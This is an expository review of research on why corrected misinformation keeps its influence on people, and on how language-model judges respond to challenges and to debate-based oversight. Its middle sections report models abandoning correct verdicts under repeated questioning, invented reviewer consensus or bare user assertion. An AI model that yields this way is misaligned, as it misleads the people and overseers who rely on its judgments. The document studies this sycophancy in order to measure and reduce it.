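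Later research mostly supports including an explanation in a correction. Walter and Murphy found that corrections that appealed to coherence did better than those that relied on fact-checking or the speaker's credibility. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* repeats the advice that the new explanation should explain as much as the old one and be about as complex. If a critic only says that a claim is wrong, the evaluator has to find a replacement and may not find one.

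People can also keep believing a corrected claim because they have thought of their own reasons for it. *Countering False Beliefs* (Chan, Jones and Albarracín, 2017) describes an experiment by Greitemeyer in which participants read about a published finding and then learned that the journal had retracted the article. They still believed the finding more than a control group did, apparently because they had thought of reasons why it would be true. Those reasons did not depend on the article, so the retraction did not undermine them.

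Simple forgetting can't explain the effect, because most participants in these experiments remember the correction when asked about it. They may still fail to think of it while answering a question about explosions. If so, reminders should help, and the recent experiments on fading described below suggest that they do.

The evidence for familiarity is weaker. If familiarity were the main cause, repeating a false claim to correct it would be risky, and the order of the sentences might matter. Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021), in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, ran four experiments on correction format and concluded that it makes little difference. *The truth sandwich format does not enhance the correction of misinformation* tested the popular advice to put the false claim between two statements of the truth. In experiments with 1,046 people,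 this format worked no better than stating the false claim first and then the facts, and both were highly effective.

Distrust of the corrector is harder to assess. It probably matters, but it does not seem to fully explain why corrected claims keep their influence. *Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits* reports that people believed a correction more when the corrector seemed expert and honest. But in other experiments, corrections from the World Health Organization and from anonymous Facebook users had similar effects. *Vaccination against misinformation* describes a tendency to believe the original claim more than the retraction, whoever makes the retraction.

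### How much influence remains

Two meta-analyses measured the remaining influence and reached very different figures. *Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) pooled 52 samples with 6,878 participants. Misinformation changed people's beliefs by 2.41 to 3.08 standard deviations, depending on the method of analysis. Corrections had an effect of 1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations, and the influence that remained after correction was 0.75 to 1.06, which most psychologists would call large.

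Walter and Tukachinsky (2019) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*. People who had read a false claim and its correction were slightly less accurate than they would have been if the correction had fully worked. The correlation was only −0.05 and barely significant (p = 0.045).

The estimates differ partly because the same effect is a smaller number as a correlation than as a standardised difference. But a correlation of 0.05 is equivalent to about 0.1 standard deviations, so the first estimate is still seven to ten times as large.

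The choice of experiments probably explains much of the rest. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Debunking Study Suggests Ways to Counter Misinformation and Correct ‘Fake News’* reports that the 2017 analysis covered 20 experiments from eight research reports. Most used false news accounts of events such as robberies, a traffic accident and the warehouse fire. Participants in such an experiment know nothing about the event except what they read, so a false report can change their answers a great deal, and a large effect can remain after the correction. The remainder is less striking as a share of the original effect. It is about a third, though this is only a rough guide because these averages can't simply be subtracted from one another.

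A small average can also result from large effects in opposite directions. In the four-country fact-checking experiments, people who read a false claim and then its fact-check ended up believing the claim less than people who read neither. Such a result counts as a negative remainder, and a few of them could offset several studies like the warehouse-fire experiment, in which the corrected claim kept its influence. If Walter and Tukachinsky's collection contained more claims about which participants already had opinions, we would expect a small average.

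Another reason the larger estimate is probably too high is that Chan and Albarracín saw the same signs of publication bias in the 2017 data as in their later analysis of science misinformation. Simmons's figure of 0.39 for persistence in the later dataset lies between the other two estimates. No single number is likely to hold for corrections in general.

Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked less well if people had heard the false claim from a credible source, had met it several times, or had to wait for the correction. Corrections worked better if they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview, or came from the source of the false claim. The 2017 analysis found that a false claim's influence persisted more when people had produced reasons in favour of the claim, and less when they had argued against it. More detailed corrections went with larger correction effects but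 also with more persistence. This may be because researchers write longer corrections for claims that are harder to dislodge.

A corrected claim's continued influence also depends heavily on the story. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* gave readers either the warehouse fire or a story about a van crash. After a plain correction, 65% of those who read about the fire both acknowledged the correction and used the false claim at least once. For the van crash the figure was 22%, and most readers showed no continued influence. *Did he or didn't he?*, a 2025 study, looked at impressions of people instead of events. Participants read 27 statements about a man called John, including a damaging one, such as a claim that he'd had an affair with his best friend's wife. The experimenters retracted the damaging statement for some participants.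 The evidence that it still hurt John's reputation after the retraction was mixed.

These results weaken the claim that continued influence is a general feature of human memory. Much of the classic evidence comes from a few invented stories, and the warehouse fire story may be unusually good at producing the effect. Its oily smoke and explosions point so strongly to paint and gas that readers have few other explanations once the paint is ruled out.

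### Warnings about misleading information

Research on eyewitnesses has more hopeful results. In a typical experiment, people watch a car stop at a yield sign, then answer questions that mention a stop sign, and many later remember a stop sign. *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect* (Blank and Launay, 2014) combined 25 papers in which researchers warned people about such misinformation just before testing their memory. On average, the warnings cut the effect by more than half.

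The warnings ranged from mentioning that some details might be wrong to identifying exactly which detail was false. In one study that used the more specific kind, the effect almost disappeared. Warnings that explained why the experimenters had planted false details also seemed especially effective, but only three studies had used them. A larger analysis, *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, covers 480 studies and 59,079 participants and also finds that warnings given afterwards reduce the effect.

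Blank and Launay also found that the warnings hardly reduced accuracy on details that participants had not been misled about. The warnings therefore increased participants' sensitivity without making them much more sceptical, which few of the interventions discussed so far have done.

It is unclear how far this applies to the warehouse fire, because readers of that story have no earlier memory to go back to, while an eyewitness can try to remember the yield sign they saw. Warnings before the story have been less effective. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), participants who learned about the continued influence effect in advance still relied on the retracted claim, though less than they otherwise would have.

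### Fading corrections and unchanged decisions

A correction that works at first may not last. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* reports two experiments, with 6,983 people, in which the effects of fact-checks had largely faded within two weeks. In the second experiment, the researchers varied the delay before they questioned people again and found that short reminders about accuracy made the effects last longer. This fits the view that people later fail to recall the correction better than the view that they rejected it in the first place.

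In other studies, the effects of corrections faded more slowly. Most effects in the four-country experiments were still detectable after more than two weeks, and those of the conversations with AI about conspiracy theories lasted for two months. Those conversations dealt at length with each person's own reasons, which may have left fewer gaps to fill. A test given a few minutes after a correction is weak evidence of how long its effect will last.

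Even a lasting change in belief may not change a decision. *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, by Nyhan, Reifler and their former critics, reported no detectable change in Donald Trump's supporters' opinion of him after a correction of his statement about crime. Their reasoning may still be sound, because a voter who likes a candidate's policies on trade or abortion may have no reason to abandon the candidate over one wrong statistic.

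It would be more worrying if people formed an opinion because of a false claim and kept it after they stopped believing the claim. Political scientists call this effect a belief echo. The 2026 experiments on fading found no lasting belief echoes, which is some evidence that this form of continued influence is less common in politics than the warehouse fire example might suggest.

Even scientists often keep citing discredited evidence. Chan, Jones and Albarracín's chapter mentions an article on a protein from abdominal fat that other researchers cited 776 times after its retraction, about three times as often as before. A trial of omega-3 supplements for lung disease was cited 52 times after its retraction, and only two of those citations mentioned the retraction. But many of these scientists probably never heard about the retractions, in which case they weren't resisting a correction.

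### When a judge tells jurors to disregard evidence

When a witness mentions inadmissible evidence, the judge tells jurors to disregard it and reach a verdict as if they had never heard it. Carretta and Moreland tested such instructions in 1983. According to Johnson and Seifert, participants remembered the instruction when asked, but the inadmissible evidence still influenced their judgments.

This looks like the warehouse fire result, with a defendant's freedom at stake. But judges exclude some evidence because it is unreliable and some because the police obtained it illegally. Jurors have a reason to stop believing a retracted laboratory result, but when an illegal search turned up a real murder weapon, the judge is asking them to ignore something that is probably true.

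Jurors who still consider the weapon as evidence are disobeying the law, but they may well judge more accurately whether the defendant did it. An experimenter who counts all use of excluded evidence as error will mix up poor reasoning with reluctance to follow a rule. Obeying the instruction could even count as a corrupting change in the earlier table of outcomes.

### Is some continued influence reasonable?

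A similar objection applies to ordinary corrections. The experimenter knows that the closet was empty, but the reader knows only that an investigator first reported paint and later reported none. A reader who thinks the second report might be wrong should keep some belief in the first.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much. The odds that there was paint after the correction are

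odds afterwards = odds before × P(correction if there was paint) / P(correction if there was none)

Suppose a reader who never heard of the paint would put the chance that it was in the closet at 10%, and one who read the first report puts it at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. Suppose also that the investigator would report an empty closet 90% of the time if it was empty, and 10% of the time if it was not. The correction then divides the odds by nine, which lowers the probability to 50%. Half of the 80-point rise from the first report remains, even though the reader has made no mistake. If the investigator were right 99% of the time, the probability would fall to about 8%, which is below the original 10%, so the first report would have no continued influence.

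Readers have good reasons to doubt the correction in the warehouse story. The same investigator gives both reports and never explains the discrepancy, and the oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes all suggest that the first report was right. Evidence of arson makes the second report easier to believe. Its success in reducing the first report's influence therefore supports the view that readers doubted the correction about as well as it supports the view that the correction left a gap in the story.

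The study that compared the warehouse fire with the van crash also varied the explanation readers got for the false claim. In the fire story, 81% of readers remembered the correction but still used the claim when told it had been an honest error, compared with 50% when told it had been a lie. One might expect this difference if readers were judging how much the original source could have known. In the van crash story, however, the figures were 25% and 18%, so the pattern may not be general.

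Participants can remember a correction without believing it, so testing their memory of it does not show whether they accepted it. A better test would ask each participant how likely it is that the closet was empty. If people who are nearly certain that it was empty still blame the explosions on gas cylinders, they are reasoning badly. If most of the people who blame the cylinders doubt the correction, the remedy is to give them better evidence that it is true.

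## The case that model judges yield to any challenge

Readers of the warehouse story often changed their minds too little, and kept blaming the paint after they learned that the closet was empty. Many researchers who study language models worry about the opposite fault. They argue that a model often changes its answer just because someone disagrees, whatever reasons the challenger gives. If a model judge did this, its second verdicts would reflect little more than that someone had objected.

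*Jagged Judges* reports that a single "Are you sure?" lowered models' accuracy by 5 to 25% in the 2023 FlipFlop experiment. That experiment and most later research tested models as assistants answering a user's questions, rather than as judges.

### Nine judges under pressure

*Jagged Judges*, which Meta published in August 2026, covers 14 judging tasks and nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The models decided, for instance, whether a chatbot's reply was safe, or whether a person or an AI had written a passage. They either chose between two verdicts or gave a score from 1 to 5. For scores, only a move of at least two points counted as a change.

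The baseline of 2 to 9% mentioned earlier is how often verdicts changed for no good reason. The researchers measured it by repeating the identical prompt, adding random characters with a note to ignore them, or swapping the order of two opposing arguments.

The researchers then challenged every verdict with four scripts. One only asked whether the judge was sure. Another gave a short argument for the opposite verdict, and a third credited such an argument to an expert with 15 years' experience. The last claimed that three independent reviewers had all reached the opposite verdict, and gave an argument from each. The scripted challenges changed 25 to 71% of verdicts. A persuader model that adapted its arguments to the judge's replies changed even more.

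The effect depended heavily on the script used to challenge the judge. On the three tasks that scored safety from 1 to 5, asking up to ten times whether the judge was sure changed 12 to 14% of verdicts, while a counterargument changed only 2 to 3%. The three invented reviewers changed 39 to 48%. The judges therefore didn't yield to just any challenge, but it is not reassuring that repeated questioning changed more verdicts than a counterargument did.

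Some judges changed their verdicts much more often than others. On average, the first scripted challenge changed 32% of GPT-5's verdicts and 26% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. It changed 7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's and 9% of Grok 4.1's, only slightly more than when nobody objected. A model's consistency when asked again was a poor predictor of whether it would keep its verdicts when challenged. Claude Opus 4.6 changed 2% of its verdicts when asked again, the lowest rate of any model, but 44% under sustained pressure.

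These rates probably overstate how often a typical judge changes its verdict in ordinary use, because the researchers chose borderline items. On an unfiltered sample from one safety dataset, the scripts changed 12 to 20% of verdicts, compared with 18 to 29% on the selected sample. The study also has no human comparison, and people might waver on such items too. The medical students described earlier changed 17% of their diagnoses even though nobody disputed them.

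### Blind to the truth, or right to begin with?

Five of the six datasets have labels for the right verdict. Of the verdicts that changed under scripted pressure, 56 to 63% moved away from the label. The researchers examined 60 combinations of dataset, scale and type of pressure, and the changes were corrective significantly more often than not in only three.

Accuracy falls when corrupting changes outnumber corrective ones, and *Jagged Judges* concludes that sycophantic tendencies consistently overpower accurate reassessment. But a judge whose first verdicts are mostly right, like the invented evaluator earlier, could produce the same pattern while still responding to the truth.

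The net-gain condition can separate the two explanations. With *a* again for starting accuracy, and *c* and *r* for the chances of abandoning a right verdict and repairing a wrong one, the share of changes that are corrupting is

*s* = *ac* / [*ac* + (1 − *a*)*r*]

which rearranges to

*r*/*c* = [*a*/(1 − *a*)] × [(1 − *s*)/*s*]

If a judge's changes of verdict were unrelated to the truth, *r* would equal *c*, and its corrupting share would equal its starting accuracy. With a corrupting share of 60%, close to the observed figures, the ratio depends on starting accuracy as follows.

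| Starting accuracy | Implied *r*/*c* | What the judge is doing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | Giving up right verdicts more readily than wrong ones |
| 60% | 1.0 | Ignoring the truth |
| 70% | 1.6 | Somewhat sensitive to the truth |
| 80% | 2.7 | Clearly sensitive to the truth |
| 90% | 6.0 | Highly sensitive to the truth |

*Jagged Judges* does not report starting accuracy, so its results fit any row of this table. Starting accuracy should be low on borderline items, though, and verdicts changed most often on items on which the nine judges had initially disagreed. When judges disagree on a two-way verdict, some of them must be wrong. This calculation depends on starting accuracy for the items where verdicts tend to change, and that is probably lower than the overall figure.

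That makes the less favorable rows more plausible, at least for hard cases. But some contested items may also be mislabeled, which would make it harder to distinguish changes that corrected a verdict from changes that corrupted one. The study is good evidence that challenging every verdict made these judges less accurate, but weaker evidence that they could not tell a good challenge from a bad one.

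### The same argument as a reply and as an option

A more direct test of whether a model responds to an argument's content keeps the argument fixed and changes how the model receives it. Kim and Khashabi (2025) did this in *Challenging the Evaluator*, using eight models and multiple-choice questions on subjects such as logic and medicine. They paired each model's answer with a different answer from another model, along with the other model's reasoning. The original answer was right in about half of the pairs, and the rival answer was right in the rest.

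In one condition, a user sent the rival answer as a follow-up message. In the other, the model saw the question and both answers in a single prompt and chose the more accurate one. Seven of the eight models picked the rival more often when it came from a user, while GPT-4o mini picked it more often in the side-by-side comparison. On average, the models picked the rival 56% of the time after a follow-up and 44% of the time in the side-by-side comparison. Llama 4 Maverick abandoned 50% of its right answers after a follow-up, but only 26% in the side-by-side comparison.

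The researchers also varied how much reasoning the follow-up contained and how casually the user wrote. The table gives averages over the eight models. Its last column is the break-even accuracy, *r*/(*r* + *c*), above which challenging every answer would do more harm than good.

| How the model met the rival answer | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
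| Side-by-side comparison | 31% | 56% | 64% |
| Follow-up with full reasoning | 45% | 66% | 59% |
| Follow-up with half the reasoning removed | 34% | 52% | 60% |
| Formal follow-up with only the answer | 16% | 32% | 66% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is …" | 43% | 65% | 60% |
| "The answer should be …" | 76% | 93% | 55% |

Reasoning made both true and false challenges more persuasive. When a full argument was added to a bare answer, the share of wrong answers corrected rose by 35 percentage points, but the share of right answers abandoned also rose by 29 points. A judge therefore can't treat detailed reasons as a sign that a challenge is sound.

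The last row is the best evidence for the view that models yield regardless of what the challenge contains. Models adopted the rival answer 84.5% of the time after the casual follow-up, "The answer should be C", and 24.1% of the time after the formal follow-up with only the answer, even though the casual one gave no more information. The instructions may explain part of the gap. The formal version asked the model to consider its own earlier analysis, while a model could take the casual version as an order to answer C.

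Even so, the models corrected wrong answers more often than they abandoned right ones in every row. They also responded somewhat to the quality of an argument. Kim and Khashabi had another model grade 319 pairs of arguments on a 25-point scale. On average, the rebuttal scored 0.9 points higher than the original argument when the challenged model changed its answer, and 2.6 points lower when it kept its answer.

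This sensitivity raised accuracy in the experiment because only about half of the first answers were right. If the same rates held for a judge whose first answers were 80% right, every kind of challenge in the table would lower its accuracy. The rates may not hold, because questions on which two models disagree are harder than most.

### Some models check before they change

The main objection to this view is that a single flip rate combines different behaviours, some of which are appropriate for a good judge. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested this with SycoLens, a procedure that replays a question, a model's answer and one line of pushback. As a second-look control, they also replayed the same exchange without the pushback. They ran about 760,000 replays with eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

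In one part of the study, models judged whether the narrator's action in each of 240 short moral stories was wrong or acceptable. Some pushback stated the opposite opinion, and some disputed the answer without saying what it should be. If models had a general tendency to yield, those that moved most under one kind of pushback should also have moved most under the other. Across the ten models compared, the average rank correlation between the two was −0.01, or practically none. Within each kind, the models ranked similarly across different wordings, with correlations above 0.8.

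GPT-5 mini, for instance, moved by 38 percentage points when a fairly confident user stated the opposite opinion, but by only 5 when a user hesitantly disputed its answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved by 3 points in the first case and 15 in the second, and Claude Opus 5 barely moved in either. A developer who tested only one kind of pushback could easily choose the wrong judge.

The correlation rose to 0.65 when a model had to reply yes or no, but pressure also made "no" more likely, whether the question was "was the action wrong?" or "was it acceptable?". The correlation was 0.34 when measured with only the wording for which this shift could not make the model appear to yield more than it did.

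Models yielded most on stories where their initial answers were split. The effect of pushback was nearly 40 points larger there than on stories where all 21 of a model's initial answers agreed. That difference looks like reasonable uncertainty, but uncertainty doesn't explain all of the yielding. For the three models that opinions moved most, about half of the total effect came from stories with unanimous initial answers, because there were so many of them.

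The moral stories have no agreed right answer, so changes on them can't be scored as corrective or corrupting. For that, Huang and Zhang used an arithmetic task in which a model tracks two counters through repeated steps and says whether one of them passes a threshold. They calculated how much more often a model gave up wrong answers than right ones under pushback. Six models took part, and two of them responded in opposite ways to a user's fairly confident contrary opinion:

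- Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 points. Pushback often made it work through the problem again. Without pushback, 15% of its replies contained visible calculations. Under four of the six civil lines of pushback, 70 to 91% did, and about nine in ten of those replies reached the right answer.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. Most of its changes came in replies with no visible calculation, and 98% of such replies switched to the other side.

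A flip rate would count both models as sycophantic to some degree, but challenges would generally lower accuracy only for Haiku. For the other model, *r* exceeds *c* by 51 points, so the break-even accuracy is at least 67%, its value when *r* is 100% and *c* is 49%. Haiku's *r* is smaller than its *c*, so challenging every answer would lower its accuracy whenever it started at 50% or better.

Reasoning before answering may therefore help a judge resist challenges. *Jagged Judges* provides some support, since the three of its nine judges that ran with reasoning switched on kept the most verdicts under pressure, at 79 to 81%. In the closest comparison, the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 kept 81% of its verdicts and the non-reasoning version kept 65%. A judge can keep a wrong verdict, though, and other differences between the models could explain part of the gap.

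Written reasoning can also make a model less likely to correct a mistake. Huang and Zhang replaced some of Sonnet's arithmetic answers with full derivations, a few of which contained a planted error. When a user disputed the answer, a correct derivation made Sonnet much less likely to abandon a right answer, but a faulty one also made it less likely to abandon a wrong answer. Sonnet still corrected the faulty derivations far more often than it abandoned the correct ones, and the effect of correct derivations was uncertain on new problems.

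This reply is strongest for questions that a model can work out again, and weaker when a judge has to decide whether an essay is persuasive or a joke is toxic, since there may be no calculation to repeat.

### Deference to users or to evidence

Another reply is that models yield mostly because they treat a user's claim as evidence and give it too much weight, as *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues. Researchers often explain sycophancy instead as approval-seeking, which models learn because people rate agreeable answers more highly during training.

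In one study, four models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, answered factual questions that came with a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the claim came from an apparent expert, a reference work or a lookup tool than when it was the user's own belief. They also adopted it more often when the prompt described the source as more accurate. When the user and a trusted source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's answer. Telling a model that the user would never see its reply made little difference.

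These models responded to more than disagreement alone, so it is false that they yield to any challenge. But the prompt indicated a claim's support only in a few words that anyone could have typed. The models could distinguish well-supported claims from poorly supported ones only if those words were accurate, so this ability is of little use against a challenger who falsely claims an expert's support.

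### The price of a firmer judge

Training or telling a model to hold its ground against bad challenges could also make it resist good ones. A test that measures only how often the model gives in would count this added resistance as an improvement.

Shapira and colleagues found such a pattern between models. On half of the questions compared, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct. Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions and Sonnet 5 adopted 78%, so Opus looks much less sycophantic. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus adopted 27% and Sonnet 98%.

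Half of the suggestions were right, so a model that judged them perfectly would have adopted 50%. Neither model is a good judge of such claims. Opus must have rejected at least 46% of the correct suggestions from trusted sources, even if it accepted none of the wrong ones, while Sonnet must have accepted at least 96% of the wrong ones.

Prompts that warned the models against deferring to users also made them less willing to accept claims from trusted sources. Across the four models, the drop in deference to users and the drop in acceptance of trusted claims had a correlation of 0.87. When the researchers removed a very small set of weights that supported sycophancy from open models, the models also became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources, though their other abilities stayed largely intact. This suggests that sycophancy and responsiveness to reliable corrections partly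 depend on the same mechanisms.

Training can have the same side effect. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four small open models to keep right answers when a user objected without evidence. They also measured how often the models corrected wrong answers after reading a note with evidence. The worst result was for Llama 3.1 8B on a fact-checking dataset. Its rate of yielding to unsupported objections fell by 33 points, but its rate of correcting wrong answers after reading the evidence fell by 49 to 54 points, depending on whether the note was presented as a reference or as the user's own claim.

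The training reduced unsupported yielding in three of the models on all four datasets. Ma and colleagues counted the trade-off in nine of those twelve cases, although some involved a loss of only one to three points. On questions about little-known people and things, however, the same Llama model became both firmer against bare objections and better at using evidence. Training on both goals at once helped further, but it did not improve both behaviours in 7 of 16 cases.

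All the evidence in this test was genuine, so an evaluator that believed everything would have scored perfectly on updating, as in the peer-review trial. The results show that training can make a model miss good evidence, but they don't show that the models could recognise bad evidence in the first place.

Instructions take fewer resources than training, but they usually bring the same trade-off. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested six methods on 23 open models, pressuring each model with answers attributed to other models. They measured how often a model kept a right answer when its peers were wrong (resistance) and how often it accepted a right answer from its peers (acceptance). The five methods that required an immediate answer fell close to a single line, with higher resistance accompanied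 by lower acceptance. An instruction to reflect, the strongest of the published methods, raised resistance by 7.9 points on general-knowledge questions and lowered acceptance by 15.3 points.

Whether the instruction helps depends on the model's starting accuracy, *a*. If peers always challenge the model with a wrong answer when it is right and with the right answer when it is wrong, the instruction raises final accuracy when *a* × 7.9 is greater than (1 − *a*) × 15.3, which is true for any model that starts above about 66%. Changing its answer less often may therefore help a fairly accurate judge, but a weak one would lose corrections it needs.

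Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, concluded that peers mislead models more easily than they correct them, so a system should verify peers' answers instead of just counting them. They showed four small open models the answers of six simulated peers. The models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers when the group was mixed and 62.9% when the peers were all wrong, while the share of wrong answers they corrected rose only from 32.7% with a mixed group to 51.5% when the peers were all right.

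The comparison exaggerates the difference. Half of the peers in the mixed group gave the right answer and the rest split between different wrong ones, so the baseline favoured the right answer. The questions a model first got wrong were probably also harder, as Qu and colleagues acknowledge, and the peers gave no reasons that might have helped it. The averages also combine two very different models. Qwen2.5 7B followed unanimous peers over 95% of the time whether they were right or wrong, while Gemma 2 9B abandoned 18% of its right answers and corrected only 5% of its wrong ones.

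Asking these models to reflect after hearing from their peers reduced both kinds of change. When all the peers were wrong, changes from a right answer to a wrong one fell from 63.9% to 41.2%. When all the peers were right, changes from a wrong answer to a right one fell from 52.7% to 33.4%. The models mostly went back to their first answers instead of checking which answer was right.

Changing the format may have a smaller downside. When a side-by-side comparison replaced a user's follow-up in Kim and Khashabi's experiment, the share of right answers the models abandoned fell by 14 percentage points, and the share of wrong answers they corrected fell by 11. An institution that uses an LLM judge could handle each appeal by giving a fresh copy of the model the original verdict and the objection as two options. The improvement is modest, and the models still abandoned nearly a third of their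 right answers in this format.

Having the model work through the question step by step before answering was the only method in Hussain and Nielbo's study that improved both measures. On general-knowledge subjects where the models could reliably derive the answer, it raised resistance to wrong peers by 7.2 points and acceptance of correct ones by 9.6. On difficult science questions and obscure facts, it produced the usual trade-off between the two. Step-by-step reasoning therefore helps least when a judge can't work out the answer alone, the situation for which Irving and colleagues proposed debate.

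## The case that hearing both sides helps a judge

Advocates of debate assume, as Irving and colleagues did, that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie, so they expect debate to help a judge who can't decide alone.

One of the early experiments used a science fiction story in which an alien ship carries off some humans. The question was what the ship mainly cares about. The right answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. A judge who hasn't read the story might believe a lone advocate who says that the masters are bounty hunters. If an opponent replies that the story never mentions bounty hunters, the advocate could disprove this with a single quotation. If the advocate doesn't provide one, the judge has some reason to believe the opponent, even without reading the story.

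### Stories the judge has not read

The first tests found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave people one argument for the right answer, one for a wrong answer, and limited time to scan the passage. These people did no better than those who saw no arguments. The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added replies by professional writers. Sixteen judges had access to the passage and up to five minutes for each judgment. When the researchers only mildly encouraged them to skip questions they were unsure of, the judges answered 74.8% correctly with excerpts from the passage but no arguments, and 72.2% when they also read the arguments and replies, a difference that was not statistically significant.

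These judges could look for the answer in the passage themselves, so they may not have needed much help. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested judges who could not read the passage. The debaters, mostly undergraduates from New York University's debate team, could read it and show the judge short, verified quotations. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). The researchers added consultancy four months after the debates began, so the two sets may differ in more than their format.

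When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate's advantage disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was less convincing than humans when arguing for the wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant did this, compared with 60% for human consultants. An opponent had little to add because judges could usually recognize the false argument on their own.

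*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found a clear benefit with AI debaters. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model picked the most persuasive one. Again, only the debaters could read the story.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

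The model judge became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. This is encouraging for advocates of debate, who want a method that keeps working as models get better at arguing. However, persuasiveness was increased by picking the best of several drafts, which is only a rough substitute for training debaters to win.

### Supplying evidence and testing it

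Debaters help a judge who hasn't read the story by revealing parts of it and by challenging each other's account of it. A consultant only reveals parts of the story, so comparing consultancy with no help gives a rough idea of how much each kind of help contributes.

People seem to have benefited more from learning about the story than from hearing both sides. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, a consultant raised people's accuracy by 18 points, despite arguing for the wrong answer half the time, and debate raised it by another 10. Michael and colleagues' judges had almost no idea of the answer beforehand, which implies an accuracy of about 50%. They reached 74% with a human consultant and 84% with a debate. By contrast, a consultant raised the language model's accuracy by only 6 points, and debate raised it by another 22. These figures don't separate the two benefits exactly, because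 judges can also question a consultant, which may draw out information that a debate would not.

The arguments that Parrish and colleagues tested could provide only the second kind of help. Both groups of judges saw the same excerpts, so the experiment isolated the effect of the arguments and found that they did not help.

An opponent can help a judge even when the judge sees less evidence. Human debaters revealed 3.5% of the story on average and human consultants 5.8%, yet judges were more accurate after debates. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more believable when an informed opponent fails to refute it, so a debater needs fewer quotations to support it. An opponent can also quote evidence that a consultant leaves out. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the mistakes judges made in consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a consultant who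 was arguing for the wrong answer.

These benefits depend on evidence the judge can trust. Khan and colleagues caution that their result applies only to debates with verified quotations. Without verification, a debater could invent a plot that supported the wrong answer, and the judge would have no way to tell.

If debate helps mainly by giving judges information, it should help less when the judge already has the same information as the debaters. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, tested this on nine tasks. When only the debaters could read an article, all but the weakest of four model judges did better with debate than when guessing unaided. Judges did better still when they were given the article.

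When nothing was hidden from the judge, as in mathematics, logic and general-knowledge questions, the results were mixed. Debate helped GPT-3.5 but made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0. Two judges did worse with a debate than without one: Gemma 7B, a small model that may not have followed the arguments, and Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging debates between copies of itself. All four models are now old, and a newer judge might benefit more from the same debates.

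Human supervisors will probably lack both information and skill that the AI system has. For example, a supervisor may not have read the million lines of code that the system has worked on, and may also be a worse programmer. Debaters can help with the first problem by quoting the relevant code. The second is harder, because a judge who can't find a mistake in a proof may also be unable to tell which debater is right about it. How much a critic can help then depends on what the critic knows and what the judge can check.

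The DeepMind experiments also raise doubts about how much rebuttals contribute. Debates usually ran for three rounds, and both debaters wrote at the same time, so neither could answer the other in the first round. Cutting the debates to one round had no significant effect on accuracy. Judges may therefore have benefited from seeing two opposing cases, each by a debater who knew what the other would defend, and not from the rebuttals.

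Human debates might be different. In a study by Michael and colleagues, a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong were ones where the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other. But this doesn't show that replies matter unless judges who stopped early were wrong more often than those who continued.

### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested how debate affects people with real convictions about the subject, which they rarely have about the details of a fictional story. Of the 68 Americans who served as judges, half held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half doubted them. They judged factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer viral aerosols than surgical masks, before and after hearing from GPT-4o. The debaters and consultants could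 cite reference sources, so the judges also received new evidence.

| Judges' views on COVID-19 | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Doubting | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points both for people with mainstream views and for doubters. Its advantage over consultancy was 15 points for the mainstream group and 5 points for the doubters, though the 5-point advantage was not statistically significant. The two groups started with nearly the same accuracy, so people's general views were a poor predictor of how well they could judge a specific claim.

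Among people with mainstream views, hearing an opponent helped mainly by keeping them from abandoning correct judgments. They abandoned 36% of their correct judgments after a consultancy but only 13% after a debate. Debate and consultancy corrected almost the same share of wrong judgments, 43% and 42%.

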